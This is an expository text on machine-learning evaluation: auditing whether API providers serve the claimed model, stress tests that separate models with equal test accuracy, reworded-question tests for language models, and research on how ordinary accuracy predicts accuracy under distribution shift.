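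False alarms stayed below 7% on all 26 endpoints that *API-TAIL* treated as honest. To simulate dishonest providers, *API-TAIL* replaced 10% of the claimed model's answers with answers from another model. With 200 requests, the power to detect the main substitutes ranged from 0.33 to 1.00. When its threshold also had to allow for all the legitimate settings, Gao and colleagues' test had zero power in the two settings where *API-TAIL* tried it. For one substitute, an earlier release of the same model running on its developer's own platform, the power was 0.42 for short answers at a fixed temperature but zero for longer answers with the provider's default settings.

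This method requires the claimed model's weights, which are not available for most commercial models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, need only a trusted endpoint for comparison. They repeatedly ask the trusted endpoint and the service being tested to pick a random letter, number or colour, because models differ in which answers they give most often. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose costs they estimated. It detected substitution at high rates across 240 pairings of a claimed model with a complete substitute. However, changing a system prompt or sampling setting could also make the audit reject a service, even if the model is the claimed one, and a dishonest provider could recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model.

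With more access, a customer can detect much smaller changes. If an API returns log-probabilities, the customer can request a single token many times and compare the average log-probabilities from week to week. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detected a single step of fine-tuning this way, at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. If the provider cooperates and samples with a known random seed, the original model and the seed together determine nearly every token. *DiFR* (2025) used this to distinguish 4-bit from unquantized models almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

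Any of these tests should first compare the trusted model with itself, to check that ordinary variation doesn't cause a false alarm. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) ran this control with two sets of answers from a 16-bit model, and the difference stayed below its false-alarm limit. The test's ability to detect a 4-bit copy depended on the model and the prompts, so a test that finds no difference may have used the wrong prompts.

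A detected difference is also weak evidence about quality. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two services correlated only moderately with the gap in their accuracy on a set of programming problems (R² = 0.39). A customer whose provider fails the test still has to count gains and losses on their own tasks to find out whether the change has hurt them.

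## Building stress tests that separate equally accurate models

A stress test checks whether a model meets a specific requirement on inputs that the ordinary test set lacks. For example, a hospital that is about to replace its X-ray machine needs a classifier that works on the new machine's images, and two classifiers that are equally accurate on the old machine's images may differ in accuracy on the new ones. A disagreement rate or a KL divergence can't show whether either model meets the requirement, because it only measures how far apart the two models are on the inputs at hand.

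### The procedure

D'Amour and colleagues used stress tests to find out which behaviours a training recipe leaves to chance. Their procedure works like this:

1. State the required behaviour precisely enough that a test could show the model lacks it. "The diagnosis must not depend on the type of camera" is precise enough, but "the model must be robust" isn't.
2. Train several models with the same recipe and data, changing only the seed.
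3. Confirm that they tie on the ordinary test set.
4. Run all of them on the stress test.
5. Compare the spread of their stress-test scores with the spread of their ordinary scores, or with the known differences between network designs.
6. Calculate the correlation between ordinary and stress-test scores. If it is strong, the models weren't really tied, and the ordinary test could already have identified the better ones.
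7. Check whether the spread is larger than sampling noise would produce.

The spread of stress-test scores across models matters as much as the average. If every model fails to the same degree, the cause probably lies in the data or the design, and a new seed won't help. If some models pass and others fail, the training recipe can produce a suitable model but doesn't do so reliably.

Someone choosing between two finished models can skip retraining, run both on the stress test, and apply McNemar's test to the examples that only one gets right. The result applies to those two models and may not hold for the next version of either.

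### Stratified, shifted and contrastive tests

A stratified test divides the ordinary test set into groups and calculates the accuracy in each. D'Amour and colleagues did this with a classifier of skin conditions, grouping the photographs by the patient's skin type. Such a test needs no new data, but some groups may be small.

A shifted test uses inputs that differ from the training data in a known way. The evaluator can alter existing images, such as by pixelating them, or collect new ones, perhaps with a different camera.

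A contrastive test compares a model's outputs on matched versions of one input, where the evaluator knows how the change should affect the answer. D'Amour and colleagues tested language models that rate how similar two sentences are. They paired "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". A model that doesn't associate the profession with a gender should give both pairs the same rating. Averages over a whole test set can hide such an association. The evaluator doesn't need to know the correct rating for either pair.

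### Image classifiers that tie on ImageNet

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on a far bigger collection of images. They tested both groups on two shifted test sets. ImageNet-C applies artificial damage to the ImageNet validation images, here at the highest level, and ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, both in percentage points.

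| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Two randomly chosen ResNet-50s would typically differ in accuracy by about 2.7 points on pixelated images, although both are about 76% accurate on ordinary images. If their errors were independent, 50,000 test images would give a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, so noise can't explain the observed standard deviation of 2.4 points. BiT was more accurate on every test, but its accuracy still depended on the seed, most of all when the contrast changed.

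The copies' accuracy on ordinary images did not predict their accuracy on damaged ones. For every type of damage shown, the 95% interval for the correlation between the two included zero. This is partly because the copies' ordinary scores were so close that most of the variation between them was probably noise. The correlation can be much stronger across models whose ordinary accuracy varies widely.

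Pairs of ResNet-50s trained with different seeds disagreed on 16% of ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images. Part of the increase comes from ObjectNet covering only some of ImageNet's classes. On ImageNet images from those classes, the models already disagreed 24.5% of the time. The models also made far more errors on ObjectNet, which gave them more chances to disagree. On both full test sets, the disagreement rate was about two-thirds of the error rate, so the higher disagreement on ObjectNet doesn't show that the seed matters more there than the extra errors would explain.

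### Checking the spread against sampling noise

A permutation test can show whether some of the copies really are better on ObjectNet. The null hypothesis is that errors fall on the copies at random. For each image, the test keeps the number of copies that got it wrong but shuffles which copies those were, then recalculates every copy's accuracy. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how much the accuracies would vary by chance alone.

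On ObjectNet, the observed spread was larger than in nearly all such simulations (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and p < 0.001 for BiT). On the ordinary ImageNet images, the p-values were 0.20 and 0.47, so the spread there looks like noise. The difference between copies of ResNet-50 on ObjectNet is real, but few users would notice it because the standard deviation of their accuracy was only 0.2 points.

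Testing strata requires another version of the test, because accuracy varies more by chance in a small group than in a large one. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of the skin-condition classifier and calculated the variance of their accuracy for each skin type. They then shuffled the skin-type labels among the photographs to create random groups of the same sizes, and recalculated the variances. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which accuracy varied at least as much in the random group as in the real one.

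| Skin type (Fitzpatrick scale) | Photographs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

The copies seemed to vary noticeably on both type II and type IV, but after the test only type IV is likely to be a real effect, and even that is uncertain. If there were no real effects, four independent tests would still produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory. The high p-value for type V is weak evidence that the copies perform alike on it, because 109 photographs are too few to reveal anything but a very large difference.

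Sample size also complicates their test of a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease from retinal images. They fine-tuned ten copies on images from several types of camera, then tested them on a new type. The copies' AUC, a measure of how well their scores separate patients with the disease from those without it, varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set (p = 0.007). But there were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test set. If errors are independent, that difference alone would make the spread about 3.6 times as large. Their significance test allows for the uncertainty in each spread, but it doesn't remove the increase expected from using fewer images.

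Calibration provides clearer evidence. D'Amour and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for two of the ten copies. The two curves were nearly identical on each of the four familiar camera types but had visibly different shapes on the fifth. A clinic that used a fixed threshold to refer patients could therefore get different referrals from the two copies after buying a new camera. This is one of 45 possible pairs, so it shows that such differences occur but not how common they are.

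### One hundred copies of BERT

Equally accurate language models differed much more on a test of grammar. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights. Only the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples varied.

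The 100 copies' accuracy on held-out MNLI examples ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, which contains sentence pairs that a shortcut would get wrong. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This often works on MNLI, so a model can score well without relying much on word order. The table gives results for five types of pair in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it. The example pairs in the table are new ones of the same types.

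| First sentence / second sentence | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse thanked the driver. / The driver thanked the nurse. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The nurse beside the driver saw the guests. / The guests saw the driver. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The cooks saw the guard who the nurse called. / The guard saw the nurse. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The cooks saw the guard and the nurse. / The guard saw the nurse. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
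| The nurse was thanked by the driver. / The nurse thanked the driver. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The copies' accuracy on all five types combined ranged from 5% to 55%. Most did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, as expected of models that rely on the shortcut. On matching examples where the shortcut gives the right answer, every copy scored at least 93%.

The failures in the first and last rows call for different remedies. Some copies learned to detect a swapped subject and object and others didn't, so a team could train more copies with different seeds and look for a better one. Every copy failed on passive sentences, so more seeds are unlikely to help, and a team that needs to handle them would have to change the training data or the model. Even the best copy got a third of the swapped sentences wrong, so a stress test can separate models without finding one that is good enough.

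Later work suggests that the successful and unsuccessful copies differ in more than their scores. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that splitting the same 100 models by their results on the word-overlap examples gives almost the same two groups as splitting them by whether low-loss paths connect their weights.

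D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment to pretraining by pretraining a larger version of BERT with five seeds and fine-tuning each one 20 times. The 100 models had MNLI accuracies between 83.4% and 84.4%, and the rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was only 0.07. Accuracy on HANS and on other tests also depended on the pretraining seed. A stress-test result for one pretrained model therefore may not apply to another model of the same design.

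MNLI accuracy partly predicted some other behaviours. For example, its correlation with accuracy on sentences containing spelling errors was about 0.4. Results on different stress tests were mostly weakly related, so a model that does well on one may do badly on another.

Fehlauer and colleagues also found lasting differences between models trained from different seeds, using small language models newer than BERT. They measured these differences on ordinary text, so their result doesn't show how much such models would differ on a stress test.

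### Changing one thing at a time

When a low score on a shifted test shows that something is wrong, a contrastive test can help find the cause. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the walking-doctor comparison for many professions and correlated each model's preference for "woman" over "man" with the share of women in each profession in the United States. Across 100 models, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the similarity task itself.

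They ran a similar test on models that work out who a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. An earlier comparison of different types of model had found correlations from 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the seed had about as large an effect as changing the type of model. More accurate models did not rely much more on gender in either task, which suggests that a developer could reduce that reliance without losing accuracy.

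Another contrastive test concerned a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Doctors often order routine blood tests in the morning and extra tests at other times for patients who worry them. A model can therefore learn from which tests were ordered and when, as well as from their results. That may work well until the hospital changes its routine or a hospital with different habits starts using the model.

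D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks, using five seeds for each of three designs. They shifted the recorded time of day in the test data, then also removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the networks' scores spread further apart. Two networks that differed only in their seed changed different numbers of decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so removing this dependence doesn't seem to hurt performance there.

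### Rewording questions for current language models

Most people cannot retrain a commercial language model to see how much the random seed matters, but they can still compare two finished models. For a contrastive test, they only need to write each question in several ways.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions and four variants of each. In one original question, the model must decide whether the ground is wet, given that it is raining and that the ground is wet if it is raining. One variant replaces the rule with its contrapositive, that it isn't raining if the ground isn't wet. Another changes the question to whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. The answer to both is still yes. A third variant changes the question to whether the ground is not wet, so the correct answer becomes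 no. Each original and its variants form a family, which a model passes only if it answers all five questions correctly.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 98.9% | 98.9% | 92.9% |
| Original and all four variants | 60.3% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Original and contrapositive | 72.4% | 93.8% | 93.4% |
| Original and double negation | 84.6% | 93.1% | 95.4% |
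| Original and passive voice | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.0% |

GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 tie on the original questions but are 26 points apart when every variant counts. Both do well when questions are changed to the passive voice, so the gap comes from the logic rather than the rewording itself.

The last two columns show that a stress-test score can also hide differences. GPT-5.4 passed 86.6% of the families both with and without extra reasoning. But extra reasoning raised its pass rate for nested negations from 50% to 94% and lowered it for questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%. On the latter, the model answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times, and all 119 were wrong according to the answer key. Each type of question is worth checking separately, even when the totals match.

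Ordinary rewording of the questions can also separate models with equal average accuracy. Suppose models A and B both average 60%. A answers 60% of the questions correctly in every wording and the rest incorrectly in every wording, while B has an independent 60% chance of being correct on each wording of each question. With five wordings per question, A gets at least one right on 60% of the questions and all five right on the same 60%. B gets at least one right on 99% of the questions but all five right on only 8%. B is better for someone who can recognise a correct answer and try again, while A is better for someone who needs the answer to be right however the question is worded.

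In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked for such trade-offs among more than 20 language models. They had a model rewrite benchmark questions and used other models to check that the meaning stayed the same. On a sample, people agreed with those checks 97–98% of the time. Among 118 pairs of models whose average accuracy across wordings differed by at most two points, 53% changed order depending on whether at least one of five answers had to be right or all five did. Many of these reversals were small, but some were not. On MMLU, for example, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had averages within 0.1 points of each other, but Llama 3 scored 10.0 points higher when all five answers had to be right and 9.3 points lower when one was enough.

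To check whether such results came from the randomness in how a model generates its answers, Faghih and colleagues compared new wordings with repeated attempts at the same wording, using four models and three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, new wordings changed whether the answer was correct significantly more often than repeated attempts did. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, two attempts by Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time with the same wording and 17.2% with different wordings. Testing a model by repeating one prompt therefore overstates how reliable it will be for people who word the prompt differently.

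### Humanity's First Exam

Requiring repeated success also reveals differences between models on tasks that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 simple questions in 136 families of four related prompts, some with images. One task is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. They scored 18 models in three ways: on a single try, on whether they ever succeeded within a family, and on whether they succeeded consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

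The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try and succeeded at least once in every family. On the strictest score, which requires consistent success within a family, they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The lowest of the five failed this test on more than twice as many families as the highest, although their single-try scores were at most two points apart. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

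Part of the drop from about 97% to 86% would occur even if errors were independent, because a model that is right 97% of the time on each of four independent attempts gets all four right only 88.5% of the time. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that close variants confuse these models, though it does show what a user can expect when a task has to succeed every time. With 136 families, the standard error of a score near 86% is about three points, so gaps of a few points between models could be due to chance.

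### Tests built from failures

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. This keeps the exam from being too easy, but it means the scores don't estimate how often models fail on simple questions in general, because the researchers discarded the questions that all five models got right on every try. Chance also affects which questions were kept. A model that is right 95% of the time on every question will still fail at least once in four tries on about 19% of them.

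Selecting questions this way can also put the models used for the selection at a disadvantage. D'Amour and colleagues show an extreme version mathematically for simple networks whose first layer of weights stays random. A small shift of the inputs, chosen to harm one network, about tripled that network's error but barely affected an equally accurate network with different random weights. A test made from one model's failures could therefore make that model look worse than another with just as many weaknesses elsewhere. To compare two models fairly, an evaluator can choose the questions without looking at either model's answers, or collect equal numbers of failures from both.

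Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over six months and invites the public to submit everyday questions that today's models still get wrong. New questions will keep the exam hard, but scores from before and after an update won't be comparable.

A model can also have an advantage on a test because it wrote the test. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) built matched messages in a mixture of Hindi and English to check whether classifiers can tell misogynistic abuse from messages that quote or condemn it. The language model that wrote the messages then classified them without seeing the labels and got all 416 right. The paper presents this score as support for the labels. The score is weak evidence that the model would do as well on messages written by people, and comparing the model with another on this test would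 be unfair.

### Choosing what to test, and when

The most common mistake may be to test a behaviour that nobody needs. One of Gu and Chen's questions puts three negations in front of the statement that cats are mammals. Failing it matters for a system that handles formal logic, but hardly at all for one that answers customers' emails. ResNet-50's large spread on pixelated images occurred when pixelation was severe enough to leave its accuracy below 20%. A team whose cameras produce mild pixelation should test for mild pixelation. Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly for "Shock Value", meaning that a failure would look absurd. Such failures damage trust, but they aren't necessarily the ones that harm users most. D'Amour and colleagues recommend basing tests on each application's requirements instead of settling on standard benchmarks.

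Consistency alone isn't a useful requirement either. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) asked small models medical questions in several wordings. Gemma 2 gave the most consistent answers but had the lowest accuracy, 33.0–43.5% depending on the dataset, while Llama 3.2 reached 49.0–65.0%. A model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly consistent, so it is safer to count a family of reworded questions as passed only when every answer is correct.

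Choosing the tests after seeing the results makes chance differences look meaningful. If two models are equivalent and a team runs 20 independent stress tests, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level is 64%. The team can avoid this by writing down the tests and pass marks in advance. It can check any unexpected difference on new examples, as one would with the type IV skin result.

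A team also needs new examples after using a stress test to choose a model. Suppose it trains 50 networks and keeps the one with the best accuracy on pixelated images. The networks' accuracies on these images differ by much more than noise, so the chosen network will probably also do well on other pixelated images, but it may be no better than average on blurred ones. When most of the spread in accuracy is noise, the chosen network's advantage disappears even on new images of the same kind, as Jordan found when picking the best of many seeds.

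Training on the stress test carries a similar risk. A developer who adds thousands of sentence pairs with swapped subjects and objects to the training data could raise a model's HANS score without improving its grasp of other sentences. The developer can check for this by keeping some types of sentence out of training and testing on those. Keeping most of the test questions secret also helps, and Kelly and colleagues have published only about a fifth of theirs.

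## When ordinary test accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted data

When one model is clearly more accurate than another on the in-distribution test set (ordinary accuracy), it usually also does better on data from a changed source (shifted accuracy), often by a predictable amount. This is the best argument for comparing models by ordinary accuracy. However, models that tie on ordinary accuracy can still differ widely on a stress test.

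### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) evaluated more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. For each task, it took many models trained on the same source of data and plotted their ordinary test accuracy against their accuracy on shifted data. The points usually fell close to a straight line when both axes used the probit scale.

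The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The scale stretches the range near 100%, where going from 98% to 99% halves the errors. The line is then

probit(shifted accuracy) = a × probit(ordinary accuracy) + b.

One shifted test set is CIFAR-10.1, whose makers collected new images by following the original procedure for CIFAR-10 as closely as they could. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured a slope of 0.842 and an offset of −0.216 for it, which gives these predictions:

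| Ordinary accuracy | Predicted accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 69% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 95% | 88% |
| 99% | 96% |

Miller and colleagues found similarly close fits for several other shifts. Some of their data came from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten tasks with realistic shifts. An R² of 1 would mean every model lies exactly on the line.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
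|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (shrunken ImageNet photographs) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 (new images, same procedure) | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam), pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
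| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam), models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10 and several other tasks, varying a model's size, its settings, the amount of training data or the length of training changed its accuracy on both the ordinary and shifted test sets, but the two accuracies still followed the same linear relationship.

Miller and colleagues show how such a line could arise with a simple mathematical model. Suppose that each of two classes forms a round, bell-shaped cloud of points with spread σ, one centred at μ and the other at −μ. A linear classifier whose weight vector θ has length 1 then has an accuracy with probit θ·μ/σ. Now let the shift move the centres to ±(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction, and change the spread to γσ. The probit of the shifted accuracy becomes

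(α/γ)(θ·μ/σ) + (β/γσ)(θ·Δ).

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the second term is close to zero. The remaining term is the ordinary probit times α/γ, so all the classifiers lie close to a line with that slope.

This reasoning fails if the shift changes the shape of the clouds, and one of the exceptions is consistent with this. When Miller and colleagues added random noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 images, R² was 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the noise varied together across pixels in the same way as the images.

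The most serious exception is Camelyon17, a WILDS task in which a model looks for tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging over ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation, so the random seed is not the only cause.

### Why a tight line doesn't separate tied models

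D'Amour and colleagues found that among 50 ResNet-50s with similar ordinary test accuracy, that accuracy didn't predict accuracy on corrupted images. The two accuracies can still have a high R² across models whose ordinary accuracy ranges from 20% to 90%, because R² compares the scatter around the fitted line with the total spread of the models, which is large over that range.

Suppose models are spread evenly over that range on the probit scale and follow the CIFAR-10.1 line with an R² of 0.995. The remaining scatter is then about one percentage point of shifted accuracy for models near 90%. With the same scatter, R² falls to about 0.02 among models whose ordinary accuracy varies by only 0.1 points around 90%. The table shows how often the model with higher ordinary accuracy would also have higher shifted accuracy, if the scatter follows a bell curve and the less accurate model is at 90%.

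| Gap in ordinary accuracy (points) | Chance that the same model leads on shifted data |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 68% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 98% |

A two-point lead in ordinary test accuracy is therefore good evidence that a model will also lead on a shift like CIFAR-10.1, while a 0.1-point lead is hardly better than chance. CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images, so part of the scatter is sampling noise, and a lead may be a somewhat better predictor of which model has the higher true accuracy on the shifted data.

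Models tied on ordinary test accuracy also differ more on some shifts than on others. The ResNet-50s' accuracy varied far more on pixelated images than on ObjectNet. Koh and colleagues found little extra variation on the realistic shifts in WILDS. They trained each model at least three times, and the average standard deviation between runs was 2.6% on shifted data and 2.0% on ordinary data.

Koh and colleagues left two datasets out of this average because they measured shifted performance on small groups, where scores vary more. They suggest that WILDS may show less underspecification because its training data come from several sources and because they chose settings using a separate shifted validation set. The standard deviation also differed widely between tasks. On Camelyon17, it was 6.4 points at the new hospital and 5.2 on ordinary data, so even the ordinary score was unstable. For recognising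 genetic changes in cell images, it was 0.4 points on shifted data and 0.2 on ordinary data.

### Effective robustness

If shifted accuracy mostly follows ordinary accuracy, a method that raises both may simply have produced a better classifier. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) therefore defines effective robustness as a model's shifted accuracy minus the shifted accuracy predicted from its ordinary accuracy. The prediction comes from a line fitted to models trained without any special method for robustness.

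Effective robustness is useful for explaining why a model does well, but it is a poor basis for ranking finished models. Measured against the CIFAR-10.1 line, a model with 90% ordinary and 84% shifted accuracy has an effective robustness of about 3 points, while a model with 95% ordinary and 86% shifted accuracy has an effective robustness of −2 points. The second model is still the better choice for the shifted data because it gets more of those images right.

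Effective robustness can rise even when a change makes a model worse. If half the answers of a model with 95% ordinary and 88% shifted accuracy are replaced with random guesses among the ten classes, its accuracies fall to 52.5% and 49%. The line predicts only 43.5% shifted accuracy at 52.5% ordinary accuracy, so the model's effective robustness is now 5.5 points. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes, which is −39 points here. In their tests of 204 ImageNet models, few methods improved both measures, and none improved both by much.

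Pretraining on other data sometimes moves a model off the line. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, the results stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10 and satellite images but followed a different line for wildlife photographs. ImageNet networks applied to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning lost less accuracy on the new images than the line predicted. Two versions of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, were slightly above the line.

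### When better ordinary accuracy makes things worse

The line relating shifted accuracy to ordinary accuracy can also slope downwards. Suppose an animal's shape identifies it correctly in 85% of both ordinary and shifted photographs, while the background does so in 95% of ordinary photographs but only 30% of shifted ones. A model that relies on the background for a share w of the photographs, and on shape for the rest, has an ordinary accuracy of 85 + 10w percent and a shifted accuracy of 85 − 55w percent. Relying more on the background therefore lowers shifted accuracy by 5.5 points for each point it adds to ordinary accuracy.

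In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found such trade-offs in practice. They took ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten seeds and one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all ten networks, the classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital, mostly because the classifiers were trained for different numbers of epochs.

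Ordinary test accuracy varied little among the first models, so the researchers also trained groups of 24 classifiers with a penalty that pushed each to rely on different features. These classifiers covered a wider range of accuracy and made the pattern clearer. In some cases, accuracy on shifted data first rose with ordinary test accuracy and then fell.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this because of how they chose their models. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and put all ten networks in one plot, the downward trends disappeared. The plot instead showed a vertical band of models with similar ordinary accuracy and very different accuracy on shifted data. A study that keeps only the checkpoint with the best ordinary accuracy discards the models that could reveal a trade-off.

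They also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, using standard networks and well-known training methods. They don't know how common such cases are. Their examples show that it is worth checking for a positive line on each task and testing a few earlier checkpoints on shifted data before discarding them.

Wrong training labels are another possible cause. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which they had linked the type of object to the region of the world. In some runs, they also corrupted the labels with a probability of one half. The table shows how accuracy on ordinary test data was related to accuracy on shifted data.

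| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Perfect | Positive |
| Half corrupted | Perfect | Negative |
| Half corrupted | Imperfect (for example, stopped early) | Positive, but weaker |

To fit a wrong label, a network has to use some detail of the image unrelated to the correct answer. Those details can change in images from a new source, so relying on them does more harm there. In a simulation with linear classifiers and a label error rate of one half, adding training data raised ordinary accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. That error rate is extreme, but the result is a reason for caution when a model reaches nearly 100% training accuracy on labels known to be unreliable.

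### Whether the benchmarks test for shortcuts

The linear relationship may be so common because shortcuts still work on the shifted data in most benchmarks. In the animal example, suppose that classifying by background is correct for 90% of the shifted photographs instead of 30%. Shifted accuracy is then 85 + 5w percent, so it rises in a straight line with ordinary accuracy. The model that ignores the animal altogether is the best on both test sets, but it would misclassify a cow photographed on a beach.

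Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make a general version of this argument in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive conditions under which a shifted test set can reliably measure how much a model depends on a shortcut, and show that under those conditions ordinary and shifted accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation, though in most of the popular benchmarks they do. In a later version of the paper, they attribute this correlation to test sets that lack harmful changes in the shortcuts. A strong correlation is still useful to someone who expects shifts like those in the benchmark, but it doesn't show that a model is free of shortcuts.

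A shifted test set can also contain harmful changes that the average hides. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for them with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same ordinary data.
2. Record which shifted examples each model gets right.
3. Choose a number of examples, and search for the subset of that size on which ordinary and shifted accuracy have the lowest correlation.
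4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

Across 1,800 chest X-ray models, the correlation between ordinary test accuracy and accuracy on images from a new hospital system was 0.86 on all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. For wildlife photographs from a new location, the correlation was 0.89 on all 6,122 images but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. The correlation can be positive on the full set even when it is negative on most of the images, because the models' accuracy may vary much more on the remaining ones.

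The method selects examples to produce negative correlations, so finding some isn't surprising, even though the last step uses separate models. Three other results make the finding more convincing. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a weak one, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative correlations. The size of the subsets also varied widely between datasets. In PACS, a collection of drawings and photographs, the method found a clearly negative correlation on only 6% of the shifted images.

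The X-ray subset also makes some medical sense, as models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. A hospital could therefore switch to a model with better ordinary and shifted accuracy and still get worse results for these patients. It is less certain how often the line hides such cases. The researchers first wrote that the line "is often" an artefact of averaging, but changed this to "can be" in the published version.

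### Estimating shifted accuracy without labels

Checking whether a task follows the line seems to require labelled shifted data, which a team may not have. Baek and colleagues found a way around this using the agreement between two networks, which is one minus their disagreement rate. When accuracy follows a line, the agreement between pairs of networks usually follows nearly the same one. The simpler of their two methods, ALine-S, works like this:

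1. Collect several networks for the task, a labelled ordinary test set and unlabelled inputs from the new source.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair of networks on both sets.
3. Convert the agreements to probits, plot shifted against ordinary agreement, and fit a line.
4. If the points lie close to the line, apply its slope and offset to the probit of each network's ordinary accuracy, and convert the result back to an accuracy.

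For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an offset of −0.239. An ordinary accuracy of 90% has a probit of 1.28, so the estimated shifted probit is 0.876, which corresponds to 81% accuracy. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 80%.

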